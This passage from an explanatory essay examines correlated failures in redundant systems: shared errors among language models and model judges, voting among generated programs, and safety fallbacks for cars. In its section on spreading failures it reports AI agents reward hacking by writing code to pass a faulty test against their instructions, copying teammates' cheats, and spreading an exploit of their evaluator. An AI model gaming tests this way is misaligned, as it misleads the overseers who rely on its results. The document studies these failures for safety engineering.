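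Unequal difficulty explains part of this. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were about them. Errors were correlated within every group, although they would have been independent if difficulty were the only link and uncertainty measured it perfectly. The correlation was about 0.25 among the most uncertain images and close to 1 among the most certain. When a network was confidently wrong, its partner was nearly always wrong too, so disagreement between the two would seldom have revealed these errors.

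They then tried to remove the correlation by adding a training penalty whenever one network's output leaned towards the other's wrong answer. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation between two letter networks to about 0.5 and raised their combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. The strongest penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

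The joint-failure formula shows why giving up this much accuracy for lower correlation is a bad exchange. Two networks with 91% accuracy and a correlation of 0.71 are both wrong on about 6.6% of letters. Two with 72% accuracy and a correlation of 0.3 are both wrong on about 14%. Even with no correlation, the less accurate pair would both be wrong on 7.8%.

Using different sensors appears to help more than using different networks. In another experiment, each of five networks saw a three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their failures was only about 0.25. All five were wrong together on 3% of digits, compared with about 0.1% if their failures had been independent. Five views of one digit differ less than the outputs of a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, which use different physical signals, so the experiment doesn't show how low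 the correlation between real sensors is.

Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated how much data it takes to show that a correlation is low enough. For two components, the correlation has to be about as small as p before the p² term dominates. Showing this takes roughly as many labelled examples as testing the combined system directly, which is the same difficulty as with the freight train.

### Shared errors among language models

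Many AI systems use one language model to check another, or let several models vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models to see how often their errors coincide. In a set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a larger set with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

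These figures leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not the correlation that the formula uses. They still matter for voting, because a correct minority can win when the wrong answers differ from one another, but not when most models give the same wrong answer. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

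The same tendency affects models used as judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Such a judge is most likely to accept an error that it would have made itself. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as correct on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model on 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model's accuracy was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%.

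AI developers also combine different safety techniques so that one protects against the failure of another. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent and 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai also compared seven techniques against seven general conditions under which a technique might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. Developers can use this analysis to decide which combinations to examine first, but because it is theoretical, it does not provide a value for r.

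### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

With more than two components, even exact correlations between all pairs don't determine how often all the components fail together. Suppose three components each fail on 10% of demands, and each pair fails together on 1%, as independence predicts. All three could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of demands, whereas independence would give 0.1%. An engineer who found no correlation between any pair and assumed independence could therefore underestimate the joint failure probability tenfold.

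*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and measures the effect on 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of June 2026. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. Its predictions were accurate for pairs of language models but fell further short as Chen added more. For all 67, the observed rate was up to about 2.5 times the predicted rate.

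Chen explains this with the formula used above for the freight train, in which some demands make every component fail at once. Adding models reduces other joint failures but not the ones these demands cause. When all the models are wrong, neither a vote among them nor a program that picks the best model for each question can give a correct answer.

The size of the gap is uncertain because it is estimated from 17 problems, and the true share could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. The estimate also depends on the method of calculation. Chen's earlier analysis, which used an unsuitable measure of correlation in the statistical model, put the gap at 32 times. An error in the answer key would also be counted as a failure of every model. If five of the 17 problems had a wrong key, the share would fall to about 3.6%.

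Chen gave the models 79 science questions, first with multiple-choice answers and then without. For every question, at least one model chose the correct option, but for 10 of them no model wrote a correct answer without the options. With dozens of models and only a few options, some model will often guess correctly. A joint failure probability measured on multiple-choice questions is therefore too low for a system that has to produce its own answers.

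Chen advises counting how often all the models fail together and putting a confidence interval around that count. This method needs no assumption about correlation, and an engineer should test the six channels on the train the same way. It again requires a large number of demands.

### Voting among generated programs

Language models have made N-version programming easy, because they can write dozens of versions of a program in an afternoon. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. They kept only the programs that passed three basic tests, then had groups of three or five programs vote on the output.

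On average, a single program solved 88% of problems completely. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44%, respectively, of what independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Changing the programming language helped a little, but changing the instructions hardly helped at all.

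The best pair of models reached 97%, but one of the two reached 98% alone, so a developer would have done better to use only that model than to combine its output with others' by voting. The models were mostly small or already old by 2026. Newer ones may share fewer mistakes, although the results of Kim and colleagues suggest the opposite.

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and seem to have reached a more favourable result. They used the same specification, the same kind of entry test and the same number of random inputs (one million). Of 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844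 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

Much of this improvement has little to do with diversity. One program failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all failures. Without it, the average falls to about 173 failures per program, and the gain from voting looks smaller. Of the other 47 programs, 27 never failed, so any group with at least two of them was bound to have a perfect record. These groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 perfect groups.

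The remaining 5,452 groups failed about 416 times each on average, which shows the effect of shared mistakes. Many programs made the same error in geometry, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Among the 21 programs with any failures, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, often across different agents and programming languages. Voting protects a system well against one unusually bad program, but not against a mistake shared by most of the group.

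### Failures that spread between agents

The joint-failure formula uses a fixed failure probability p for each component. That is reasonable for two cameras, but AI agents that work together can see and copy each other's behaviour, so one agent's failure can change the probability that the next one fails.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could stay honest by handing in correct code, which would fail that test, or by reporting the fault. They cheated if they wrote code to pass the faulty test, against their instructions.

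When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, where agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round. The record was still empty then, so they could not have copied anyone. Vaid found that the cause was an extra line in the team instructions, under which any code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. When single agents received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated. Part of the difference between single agents and teams therefore came from an ordinary change in the inputs. A developer would have found it by testing single agents with the exact team instructions.

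Agents also copied each other's cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent copying. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A rough calculation shows how much this can change a failure rate. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating in the first round, the chance that at least one does is 69%. If 94% of the agents then follow any cheat they see, about two thirds of all agents cheat in the second round, on average. This is only an illustration because it combines figures from different experiments. But no value of r would have produced this result from the 7%, so the analyst has to test the group as one component.

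A similar case arose outside a controlled experiment. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to exploit the system that evaluated their solutions. The exploit spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through direct messages. Some agents hesitated at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others objected to it. The agents also used the library to build on each other's good ideas, so cutting off access to it would have reduced the benefit of working as a group.

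### A simple fallback and its costs

One limit on joint failure holds whatever the correlation is:

P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of the two failure probabilities

If a learned detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and a fallback fails on 1 demand in a million, they fail together at most 1 time in a million, whether or not their failures are independent. But if the analyst relies on this bound, the fallback has to meet the whole target by itself, which is realistic only if it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works.

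*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design of this kind for cars. A learned system drives, and a separate safety layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional geometric algorithm. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the safety layer has detected, the safety layer brakes. Earlier work proved that the algorithm detects any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is its distance and k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. Obstacles farther away must be taller for detection to be guaranteed, which limits how fast the car can drive and still be guaranteed to stop in time.

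The proof holds only if the car stays below that speed, the sensors work and the obstacles stand still or move away. An analyst therefore replaces the fallback's failure probability with the probability that at least one of these conditions is not met. Suppose this happens in 1% of encounters. The learned detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, so if its misses were independent of the conditions, the joint probability would be 1 in 100,000. But a child who runs into the road violates the movement condition and may also be hard to detect. In the worst case, all the detector's misses happen when the guarantee doesn't apply, and the fallback catches none of them.

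The fallback also makes the ride worse. In the earlier design, the safety layer treated every obstacle in view as if it were in the car's path, and its only response was to bring the car to a complete stop. Bansal and colleagues propose that the safety layer first send the obstacle's location to the learned planner and brake only if the planner finds no other safe route. They also propose that it use lane boundaries from the learned system to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, ease off the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignore the rest.

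Using learned lane boundaries brings back some of the dependence that the fallback was meant to remove. If the learned system gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the safety layer may decide that the obstacle is in another lane. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error alone makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the same for an obstacle error, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the probabilities of an unsafe plan are:

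no safety layer: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

original safety layer: f₁

safety layer that uses learned lanes: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

For example, these are 0.84, 0.2 and 0.52 when f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5. Bansal and colleagues treat such double errors as outside the guarantee and assume in their tests that the lanes are correct. They justify using the lane boundaries by calling lane detection and obstacle detection independent, meaning that neither function uses the other's output. But in their test system, one network performs both functions using the same camera and laser data, so low sun could cause errors in both at once.

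The two changes were tested in separate driving simulators because the learned system in one simulator could not accept instructions from the safety layer. The main scenarios had a stationary obstacle, clear daylight and no other traffic. To decide whether smoother driving is worth the added risk, an engineer needs to know how often lane and obstacle errors coincide on real roads, which has not yet been measured.
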